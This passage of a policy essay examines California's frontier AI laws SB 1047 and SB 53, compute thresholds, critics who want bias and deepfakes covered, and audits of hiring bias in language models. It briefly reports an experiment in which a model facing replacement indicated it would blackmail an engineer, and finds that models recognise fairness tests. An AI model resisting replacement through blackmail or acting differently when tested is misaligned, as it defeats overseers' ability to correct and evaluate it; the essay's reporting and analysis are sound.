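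This history supports limiting what companies must do rather than which harms the law covers. SB 1047 also covered only catastrophic harm, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 differed mainly in its duties, dropping the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Those lighter duties probably did more to win Newsom's signature than the list of harms did. Adding discrimination might still have lost votes by bringing in more opponents, but we can't tell from the fate of these two bills.

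### What the California Report recommended

Three academics led the working group that Newsom appointed after the veto: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were the lead writers. Wiener recalled that two of the leaders had opposed SB 1047 and that the third was more sympathetic. The group released a draft in March 2025. On June 17, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the final version, which incorporated public comments.

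The writers followed an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in separating harms by the strength of the evidence for them. The evidence was already clear for scams, sexual deepfakes, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It was unclear but growing for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts disagreed about whether these dangers were months or decades away.

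The working group argued that governments need not wait for certainty before acting. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave also count as evidence. They reported that the case for concern had become stronger between March and June. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

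That was a considerable change from 2024, when the backers of SB 1047 conceded in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that existing models lacked the extreme capabilities the bill addressed. Lofgren's complaint that the risks were hypothetical was much stronger when she made it than a year later.

The report's thresholds concern which companies and models a law should cover, and not how many people must be hurt. The working group thought that no single measure would do, and wanted officials to be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. They also cautioned against relying on the size of the company, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially dangerous models. SB 53 relies on revenue anyway. It took up other recommendations more faithfully:

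| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices, security practices and testing before release | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
| Publish how companies acquire data and what effects models have after release | No |
| Strengthen independent assessment and protect outside evaluators | Large developers must describe how they use evaluators; no audit and no special protection |
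| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that may be legal | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size, and keep thresholds easy to revise | Revenue threshold kept; a state department may recommend changes |

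The legislature chose the words "for catastrophic risk" in the first row. The working group took no position on any bill. It focused on frontier models because it understood that Newsom had asked it to, and it acknowledged that it had not covered jobs, data centers or every kind of misuse. Its advice to focus on marginal risk also leaves room for everyday harms, since criminals can now use AI to clone a relative's voice and ask for money, which they could never do with search engines. The report strongly supports making companies disclose what they know about catastrophic risk, but it does not argue that a law should cover nothing else.

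### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

Three groups sponsored SB 53: Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047. By September 2025 the Assembly committee's register listed more than 50 supporters. Many were AI safety organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, but the list also included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and several parents' groups.

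Some of these supporters, including TechEquity Action, plainly cared about everyday harms. TechEquity demands in its published principles that people have a say over AI that affects their jobs, housing and health care. A group like that could back SB 53 and still want other laws, as Wiener had argued.

The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and a Los Angeles business federation opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The committee warned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law, though both stressed the need for a single federal standard.

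The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave their objections in a joint letter. They wanted the bill to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and complained that it ignored small developers of dangerous models. They also wanted lighter and clearer duties, better protection for trade secrets, and 60 days to correct a violation, and they thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error. None of the objections that the committee printed was about the choice of harms.

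### Anthropic and the free-market case

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only major frontier developer on the list of supporters. It told the committee that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading companies already did, through disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also argued that as models grow more powerful, companies have a growing incentive to cut back on safety tests and on publishing the results, because a company that spends time on them may lose ground to one that doesn't. A legal minimum for everyone reduces that incentive. The reasoning is sound, but it also suits Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models and so faced fewer new costs than a company starting from nothing.

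In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the law for other reasons. The law requires companies to share information but leaves them free to experiment, without technical rules or government approval before release. The state can then use what it learns to write better rules, if it needs any.

The foundation praised SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms", an odd description of a law about pandemics and models escaping human control. The California Report described bias and scams as the demonstrated harms, so the principle, taken literally, would support the laws that SB 53's critics want. The foundation's case makes more sense as an argument for light duties than as one about which harms matter.

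The foundation worried that companies would file their quarterly summaries as a formality, even when nothing had changed, and that the computing threshold would go out of date. It says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match the performance of today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

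Safety advocates and free-market groups therefore agree on the narrow scope but on little else. Safety advocates put catastrophe first because it may be irreversible, and many of them would accept heavy duties to prevent it. Free-market groups value the narrow scope because it limits state regulation. The two camps split over SB 1047, even though its list of harms was just as short. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, objected that the bill applied the precautionary principle and would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The alliance behind a catastrophe-only law may not last if legislators make the law's duties stricter.

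### Is disclosure enough?

Some safety advocates accept the narrow scope but think SB 53 does too little within it. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It called the law a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country.

Its central complaint is that SB 53 does not require a company to do anything about a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already on the market. The law also sets no minimum for a safety framework, so a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these dangers because it doesn't think they matter. It could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. Since no auditor checks whether companies keep their promises, enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the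 attorney general's suspicions.

The group quoted the California Report's own warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". It also argued that the federal government would need power to act in an emergency and to update the rules, because Congress, unlike California's legislature, can take years to amend a law.

The objection is serious because, if the reason to single out catastrophe is that nobody can repair it afterward, it is strange for a law to let a company publish the risk and carry on.

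Wiener had already conceded part of this in the podcast interview. He confirmed that a company with no safety policy may simply say so, but he expected few or none to try it because of the public reaction. He predicted generally good compliance because so many people were watching, and pointed out that employees could now report dangerous conduct even where it was legal. The California Report also offers a defense. It treats transparency as a way for the state to learn whether companies' precautions are adequate, and so whether it needs stricter rules.

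The reply is convincing about companies that would publish nothing, since admitting to having no policy would be embarrassing and easy for journalists to understand. It is weaker against a company that publishes a long, respectable-looking framework with inadequate safeguards. Few outsiders could tell that the safeguards were inadequate, and the company could truthfully say it had followed the law. And disclosure can lead to stricter rules only if there is time to write them before the first disaster.

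A law can cover only catastrophe and still require more than disclosure. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, chose much the same harms as Wiener. But their original bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, and Americans for Responsible Innovation presented it as the better model. Illinois has since addressed the complaint about verification by requiring audits. New York's final act dropped the ban, however, so none of the three states requires a developer to keep a model off the market because it is too dangerous.

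## The case for regulating uses instead of model size: Newsom's 2024 veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that AI rules should consider where and how people use a system as well as how large it is. Most of the message is about which models a law should cover, not whether the law should cover only catastrophic harms.

### What Newsom objected to

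In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought size was a poor measure of danger because "smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. A law that covered only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

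Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

Some of these objections are that SB 1047 covered too little, and others are that it covered too much. It would have missed a toxin-designing model that a small biotech company trained cheaply, but covered a huge chatbot that only rewrites emails. Legislators could fix the first problem by lowering the computing threshold or testing what models can do, without changing the law's focus on catastrophe. They could fix the second by exempting harmless uses.

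Only the complaint about settings bears on the choice of harms, and only indirectly. The usual examples of critical decisions involve jobs, loans and medical care, where discrimination is an obvious risk. But the words "discrimination" and "bias" don't appear in the message. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. For other harms, he pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Wiener had described much the same division of labor to Lofgren.

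In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for not considering whether an AI system is used in high-risk environments, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on "the appropriate path forward". Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on such AI, but he didn't call for that limit in the message.

The complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. SB 1047's duties applied to a model however customers used it, but they concerned critical harm, so a developer would not have had to test how well the model summarized emails. The bill did more than Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported it, suggested when he wrote that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control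 caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations".

### Why a law about uses reaches everyday harm

Legislators who regulate uses list settings where mistakes matter, such as hiring, lending and medicine, and then ask what can go wrong in each. The EU's rules for high-risk systems work roughly this way. In lending, the obvious harms are unfair refusals and bad terms, and in medicine, missed diagnoses. These harms happen to one person at a time, so a threshold of 50 victims in one incident would make little sense.

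Such a law would cover any model used for hiring, including the one that rejects Black applicants, regardless of its training computation or its developer's revenue. An employer who used a crude scoring program from a two-person company would have the same duties as one who used ChatGPT.

But a law about uses does little to stop someone from making a pathogen with AI's help. It can require checks by banks, hospitals and employers, which operate openly and want to stay within the law. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus would ignore a requirement to carry out an impact assessment. His actions are already illegal, so another rule about his use of AI would add little. The choice between regulating models and regulating uses therefore partly determines which harms a law can address.

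### Motors, blenders and bombs

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, had already argued for regulating uses in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum. He compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons lab. Ng thought governments were sensible to regulate medical devices and weapons and leave motors alone. For AI, he wanted rules that made medical products safe and stopped loan software from discriminating.

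In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers about SB 1047, Ng extended the analogy to liability. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, he argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. That would mean fewer guided bombs, but also no blenders or dialysis machines. In his view, examining a motor can't show whether a blender is safe, because safety is a property of applications, a principle he credited to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

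As an alternative, Ng proposed that duties increase with an application's risk and reach, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would face more scrutiny than a research project with 100. The largest platforms would have to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists. He also wanted Congress to fund agencies to estimate catastrophic risks step by step.

To show how that might work, he multiplied three made-up probabilities: 0.1 percent that a leading AI system goes rogue, 1 percent that other systems fail to stop it, and 1 percent that it gains the means to wipe out humanity. The result was one in ten million over a century. He said the calculation was only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to its inputs. If each probability were ten times higher, the result would be one in ten thousand.

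Ng's case against regulating models depends a good deal on his view that these risks are tiny. He argued, for example, that making a bioweapon would remain hard because of the laboratory work. That argument became less reassuring after OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists. The motor analogy also leaves out the main worry about misuse, which is that a frontier model, unlike a motor, might supply the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks.

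### Critics of the computing threshold

Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led Newsom's working group, objected to the choice of harms more directly than he did. In an opinion piece for Fortune, Li (2024) called SB 1047's threshold "arbitrary" and wrote that, "most alarmingly", the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes. She also argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter programmers who build on downloaded models.

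The bill's shutdown duty, or "kill switch," covered only models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it would not have applied to a copy on someone else's computer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the kill switch among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

Li proposed heavy public investment in AI education and research, support for open-source development, and "uniform and well-reasoned rules". She also offered to work with Wiener. Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that she had done too little to offer a legitimate alternative. He was right about bias and deepfakes, which Li named as gaps without suggesting any rule to fill them.

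In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) pointed out that no government had justified setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than at some other number. She argued that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. For example, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. (Parameter count only partly determines training computation, since a small model trained on more data can use a lot of it.) She added that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data, but that both problems already occur far below the legal thresholds.

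The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* added that researchers publish small efficiency tricks almost every week, and that some of them compound.

Hooker suggested a threshold that changes each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. Both would still classify models, and she did not conclude that governments should regulate uses. Her paper therefore offers less support for covering discrimination than its criticism of thresholds might suggest.

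### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conceded much of this. Training computation correlates with how well a model predicts its data, prediction correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. These correlations are imperfect, so computation is a "very crude proxy for risk". They still defended it as an initial filter, because regulators need to decide early which models deserve a closer look, and capability tests and user numbers come too late for that. Computation also tracks cost. They estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing, which few start-ups could afford.

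Under this approach, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which precautions a developer must take. Heim and Koessler argued that, as a general rule, a crude measure should trigger only obligations that are inexpensive to meet, with expensive ones reserved for a more precise measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against using compute thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

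Another reply is that a general-purpose model has no particular use while its developer is training it. The finished model might end up in a tutoring app, at a bank or on a criminal's laptop. A law that regulated only applications would impose no duties in the months before the model was put into one, when thieves could steal the weights or the company could be using the model internally.

The decision to release a model matters most when the developer publishes its weights. Ng wrote that there was no known defense against people who retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and he took this as a reason not to hold developers responsible. But if nobody can put the safeguards back, a law can do little after release. A hospital can check its own copy of a model for misdiagnoses, but it can't stop a stranger from using another copy to plan an attack.

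This reply is convincing for weapons and loss of control, but much less so for hiring, where the employer can test the rankings and stop using them. Heim and Koessler accepted this difference, writing that bias and discrimination in education, hiring and public services call for rules on applications as well as on models, and that most AI rules should not depend on computation. They largely agreed with Ng about loans and job applications, but disagreed with him about whether there should also be a law on models.

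### Does more computing mean more danger?

Newsom's claim about smaller models is easier to test now than it was in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and, where it can, estimates how much computation developers used for training:

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Share of the legal threshold | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | 122 |
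| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 66% | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored about the same with about one eighty-sixth of the computation. It also scored 26 points more than GPT-4 with about a quarter of GPT-4's computation. Even GPT-5, one of the leading models of its time, may have been under the threshold. The comparison with Grok 4 probably overstates the improvement in efficiency, because Epoch thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Still, a fixed number of operations is clearly a poor measure of capability from one year to the next.

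Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that, at any one time, computation is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Companies with less of it can partly catch up by training on the outputs of stronger models, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch tentatively estimates that this narrows the gap several-fold but probably doesn't close a tenfold gap. That fits the argument in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that new dangers will probably appear first in the models built with the most computation.

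They may not stay there for long. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) called the most advanced widely available model. In October, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series, was trained with less than a twentieth of the computing power set as the threshold.

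The threshold is therefore reasonable as an early warning, because it can make the largest developers report a dangerous capability when it first appears. But it is a poor barrier to the capability's spread, since a company outside the law may offer something similar a few months later. Newsom's warning about false security was fair to that extent.

His phrase "smaller, specialized models" is harder to assess. Kimi K3 is not specialized, and with 2.7 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model available at its release. Distillation provides better evidence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 84 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, against R1's 72. This suggests that a tiny model can acquire a narrow skill much more easily than broad scientific knowledge. These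 benchmarks can't answer the important question of whether help with a pathogen is more like the mathematics or the science.

A fixed threshold will also cover more models every year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models exceeding 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from computation done when a model is used, so training thresholds are useful for screening but not enough by themselves.

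These are good reasons to revise the threshold every year or to add tests of what models can do, but not to regulate uses instead. If a cheap model can help someone make a pathogen, rules for lenders and hospitals won't prevent that.

### Why Newsom signed SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law shared the features he had criticized most:

| Newsom's objection to SB 1047 | SB 53 |
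|---|---|
| Cost and computation are the wrong test | Keeps 10^26 operations; drops the $100 million training cost and puts most duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Small, specialized models may be as dangerous | Still leaves them out, though a state department recommends updates to the definitions each year |
| No account of high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data | No change |
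| Strict standards even for basic functions | Duties still apply whatever the use, but they are lighter |
| Rules should follow evidence and keep pace | Draws on the expert report that Newsom commissioned |

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) did not mention the first three objections. He called the expert report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI while balancing innovation and public safety. He also asked the legislature to align the law with any federal standards at least as protective, so that companies would not face duplicate requirements. He had warned of false security in 2024, but now wrote that Californians could have "greater confidence" in how companies developed and deployed frontier models.

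SB 53 changed SB 1047's duties far more than its scope. Besides the shutdown requirement and the audits, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists several other provisions that SB 53 dropped: the safety duties that began before training, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, those penalties would have reached $10 million and $30 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 53 also dropped the liability for harm that Wiener later blamed for SB 1047's failure.

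Heim and Koessler's rule best reconciles the two decisions. Both bills rely on the same crude measure, but SB 53 uses it to impose lighter duties, so a governor could reasonably reject SB 1047 for its heavy duties and still accept SB 53. Newsom never gave that explanation, however, and it doesn't answer his complaint that SB 1047 ignored whether a system is used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, which applies equally to SB 53.

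Perhaps that complaint mattered less to him than the burden on developers. Less than two weeks before the veto, he said that SB 1047 might have a "chilling effect" on open-source AI (Fortune, 2024). He also had a chance to ask for a law about uses while SB 53 was being refined. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Tech Policy Press reported that Wiener's office had changed the bill to match the expert report more closely. Neither of Newsom's messages suggests that he asked Wiener to add high-risk settings or discrimination. The veto is therefore weak evidence that he wanted frontier laws to cover everyday harms.

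Li's position had also shifted. In the same press release, she, Cuéllar and Chayes said that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The law kept the computing threshold that Li had called arbitrary, and its definition of catastrophic risk still left out bias and deepfakes.

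## The case that the laws leave out harms people already suffer

Li and other critics objected that SB 1047 left out bias and deepfakes. U.S. Representative Lofgren made the same objection, and researchers had been making it about AI policy in general before the bill existed. The critics draw on four arguments, which they often combine, though a good reply to one may not answer the others. The first is that everyday harms are certain, while catastrophes are speculative. The second is that legislators have limited attention and enforcers have limited money. The third is that a law that treats only catastrophe as a matter of "safety" suggests to companies that everything else is optional. The fourth is that the people AI harms today have the least power to be heard.

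### What the critics said

Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024. In the letter, which the committee's Democrats published, she said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She listed environmental damage and lost jobs among the other harms the bill neglected. She also thought the bill was premature, because no standardized test could yet show with confidence that a model was capable of critical harm. She did support its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

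Janet Haven runs Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of AI. She addressed a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, told senators that the best way to prepare for theoretical future risks was to address the harm AI was already doing to Americans. She listed damage to workers' opportunities, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. She accepted that a doomsday scenario was possible and that legislators should consider it, but not that it should be their main concern.

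Other critics supported a catastrophe law but wanted more. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, praised a proposed California measure for dealing with harms before products reach the market. But she also told ABC News, in comments that appear in the AI Now Institute's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, that many current risks remained unaddressed, including bias in the algorithms that set workers' pay or control access to health care. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus backed SB 1047 in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* but called it "too narrow".

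SB 53 drew similar criticism. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* gives the act an average score of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of responsible AI. The lowest score is a 1 for data. The act doesn't require developers to disclose where their training data came from or how they deal with problematic material in it, and a model trained on biased data will behave in biased ways whatever its developer publishes about catastrophic risk.

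### Harms that have already happened

Haven's best evidence concerns harms people have already suffered. She cited reports of a false arrest after a facial recognition match, and of private Medicare plans that used algorithms to deny care. She also cited a 2019 study in the journal *Science*, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used health-care algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were because it predicted their medical costs instead of their needs.

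None of these systems was a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have covered any of the three cases even if California had added discrimination to its list of conduct. The cases are good evidence for rules on how police forces, insurers and hospitals use software, which is roughly what Ng wanted. They are much weaker evidence on whether a law on frontier developers should cover bias, and critics need evidence about the models those developers make to argue that it should.

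### Two audits of hiring models

Economists measure bias in hiring by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one such experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names.

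In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they made four pairs of applicants, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in each pair had identical education, work history, age and gender. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone screen.

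The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points. In 953 pairs it advanced only the White applicant, and in 443 pairs only the Black one. If an employer had screened a million Black applicants with that model, about 21,000 fewer would have advanced than if they had applied under White names. The model also favored men over women by 1.92 points.

Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favored women, one by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that developers changed how they adjust models after the main training run, first overcorrecting and then moving closer to neutral. The researchers consider a preference in either direction unfair,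 since a White applicant rejected because of his name has also suffered discrimination.

A later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups, of which one or two should look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone. After they corrected for this, none of the differences was significant. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points and could easily have been zero.

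The order of the list mattered about as much as race did. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, which is at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. An applicant listed near the bottom may therefore lose out for a reason that no discrimination law forbids.

The models were also good at recognizing obvious tests. When they saw the same application under four different names, they ranked all four equally every time, and when the researchers later asked about the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a test for fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. But a company could pass such an audit without anyone learning much about its model. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on comparisons hidden among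 applications of varying quality. The models volunteered that these were tests only 2 percent of the time.

Their results have limits. They used only names to signal race, and models may react differently to dialect or photographs. They had 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. In hiring, their measurements were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but in lending and emergency care they weren't. They also tested models on simple prompts, while employers add their own instructions and data. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The claims are unproven and concern a finished product rather than a bare model.

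The two audits make it hard to say with certainty that today's leading models discriminate against Black applicants, but they support another argument for covering bias. The preference changed direction within about a year, and its size varied widely between models from the same period, so nobody could have known a new model's bias without testing it. The race test by Gao and colleagues took 48,048 one-word answers per model, a trivial expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. No frontier law requires a developer to run such a test or publish the result.

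Even a law that did so would miss some of the worst cases. The biggest racial gap in the panel, 3.01 points in favor of Black names, came from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. That is the smallest model whose size the researchers give, and it is almost certainly far below the computing threshold. Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear racial gap.

### Is catastrophic risk still speculative?

Some of the laws' supporters have made the same distinction between harms as the critics. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called large-scale attacks and loss of control "more speculative" than harms such as bias. It described the resulting choice as an "evidence dilemma", in which a state that acts early may waste effort on useless precautions, while one that waits may be too late for any precaution to work.

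Haven went further, calling hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She contrasted them with nuclear weapons, whose effects politicians knew when they tried to limit their spread. The California Report later used nuclear weapons to make the opposite point, that people can predict some disasters without waiting to see them. The disagreement is partly about which claim needs proof. No experiment can show that AI will never destroy humanity, but researchers can test, and possibly disprove, the claim that a particular model helps novices plan a virus experiment better than a search engine does.

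Haven herself praised researchers for testing whether generative AI could design poisons and bioweapons, because the tests had shown what the models could do. The statutes mostly depend on claims that can be tested this way. Their threshold of more than 50 people is also far below doomsday, so doubts about superintelligence are a weak argument against them.

Technology companies also made the argument about speculation. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the internet trade association NetChoice and its allies, called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing a foundation model. It also quoted academic research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they can't acquire new skills on their own. That finding doesn't address most misuse, because a model that already knows enough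 can give a terrorist instructions without acquiring new skills.

Lofgren and Haven saw the uncertainty about catastrophe as a reason to protect people from other harms, while NetChoice saw it as a reason for Newsom to veto the only bill on his desk about catastrophic harm. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener warned Lofgren that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation.

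The evidence of dangerous capabilities has grown since then. In 2024 Wiener had to rely largely on forecasts. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, for example, expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. A year later there were test results, such as o3's in virology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described an experiment in which a model learned that it would soon be replaced and indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to prevent this. In 2023, one of Haven's examples of a thought experiment was a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That example looks less fanciful now that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 can turn security fixes into attacks.

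One of the committee's examples supports SB 53 less than it seems to, because a law about general-purpose models would not have covered it. In 2022 researchers modified an AI system for designing drugs to search for toxic molecules, and in six hours it produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons. This was a specialized system of the kind Newsom had warned about in his veto message.

The newer evidence counters the claim that the dangerous capabilities are imaginary, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is, because an attack also requires a willing attacker, the right materials, and defenses that fail. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, which would easily justify a disclosure law. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average is 10 deaths a year. Nobody can say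 with confidence which figure is closer, and critics are right to distrust precise estimates.

Still, a small and uncertain chance of a very large loss is a normal reason to take precautions, and disclosure is an easy one. Everyday harms are certain, which is a good reason to add protections against them but not to remove protections against catastrophe.

### Attention and enforcement money

Even if catastrophic risk is real, a law about it might take time that legislators would otherwise spend on discrimination. Marcus feared that people would forget the other issues once SB 1047 had passed or failed. Haven told senators that futuristic scenarios should not "distract Congress" from harms Americans were already suffering.

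California's record only modestly supports the argument that bills on catastrophic harms distract from bills on present ones. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener counted more than 50 AI bills at the start of the 2024 session and about 30 still pending in August. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills that September, but AB 2930, on automated decisions, had failed. It might have done better if SB 1047 had taken up less of lobbyists' and newspapers' time, or it might have failed anyway. SB 53 seems to have been less of a distraction, at least in the state senate, which passed it 37 to 0.

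Limited enforcement budgets are a more concrete problem. Stanford Law School's post on SB 53 warns of bottlenecks because injured people can't sue under the act and must rely on an attorney general who has hundreds of other priorities, including consumer protection and civil rights. State lawyers who are checking whether a developer followed its own framework have less time to investigate harms such as biased hiring tools.

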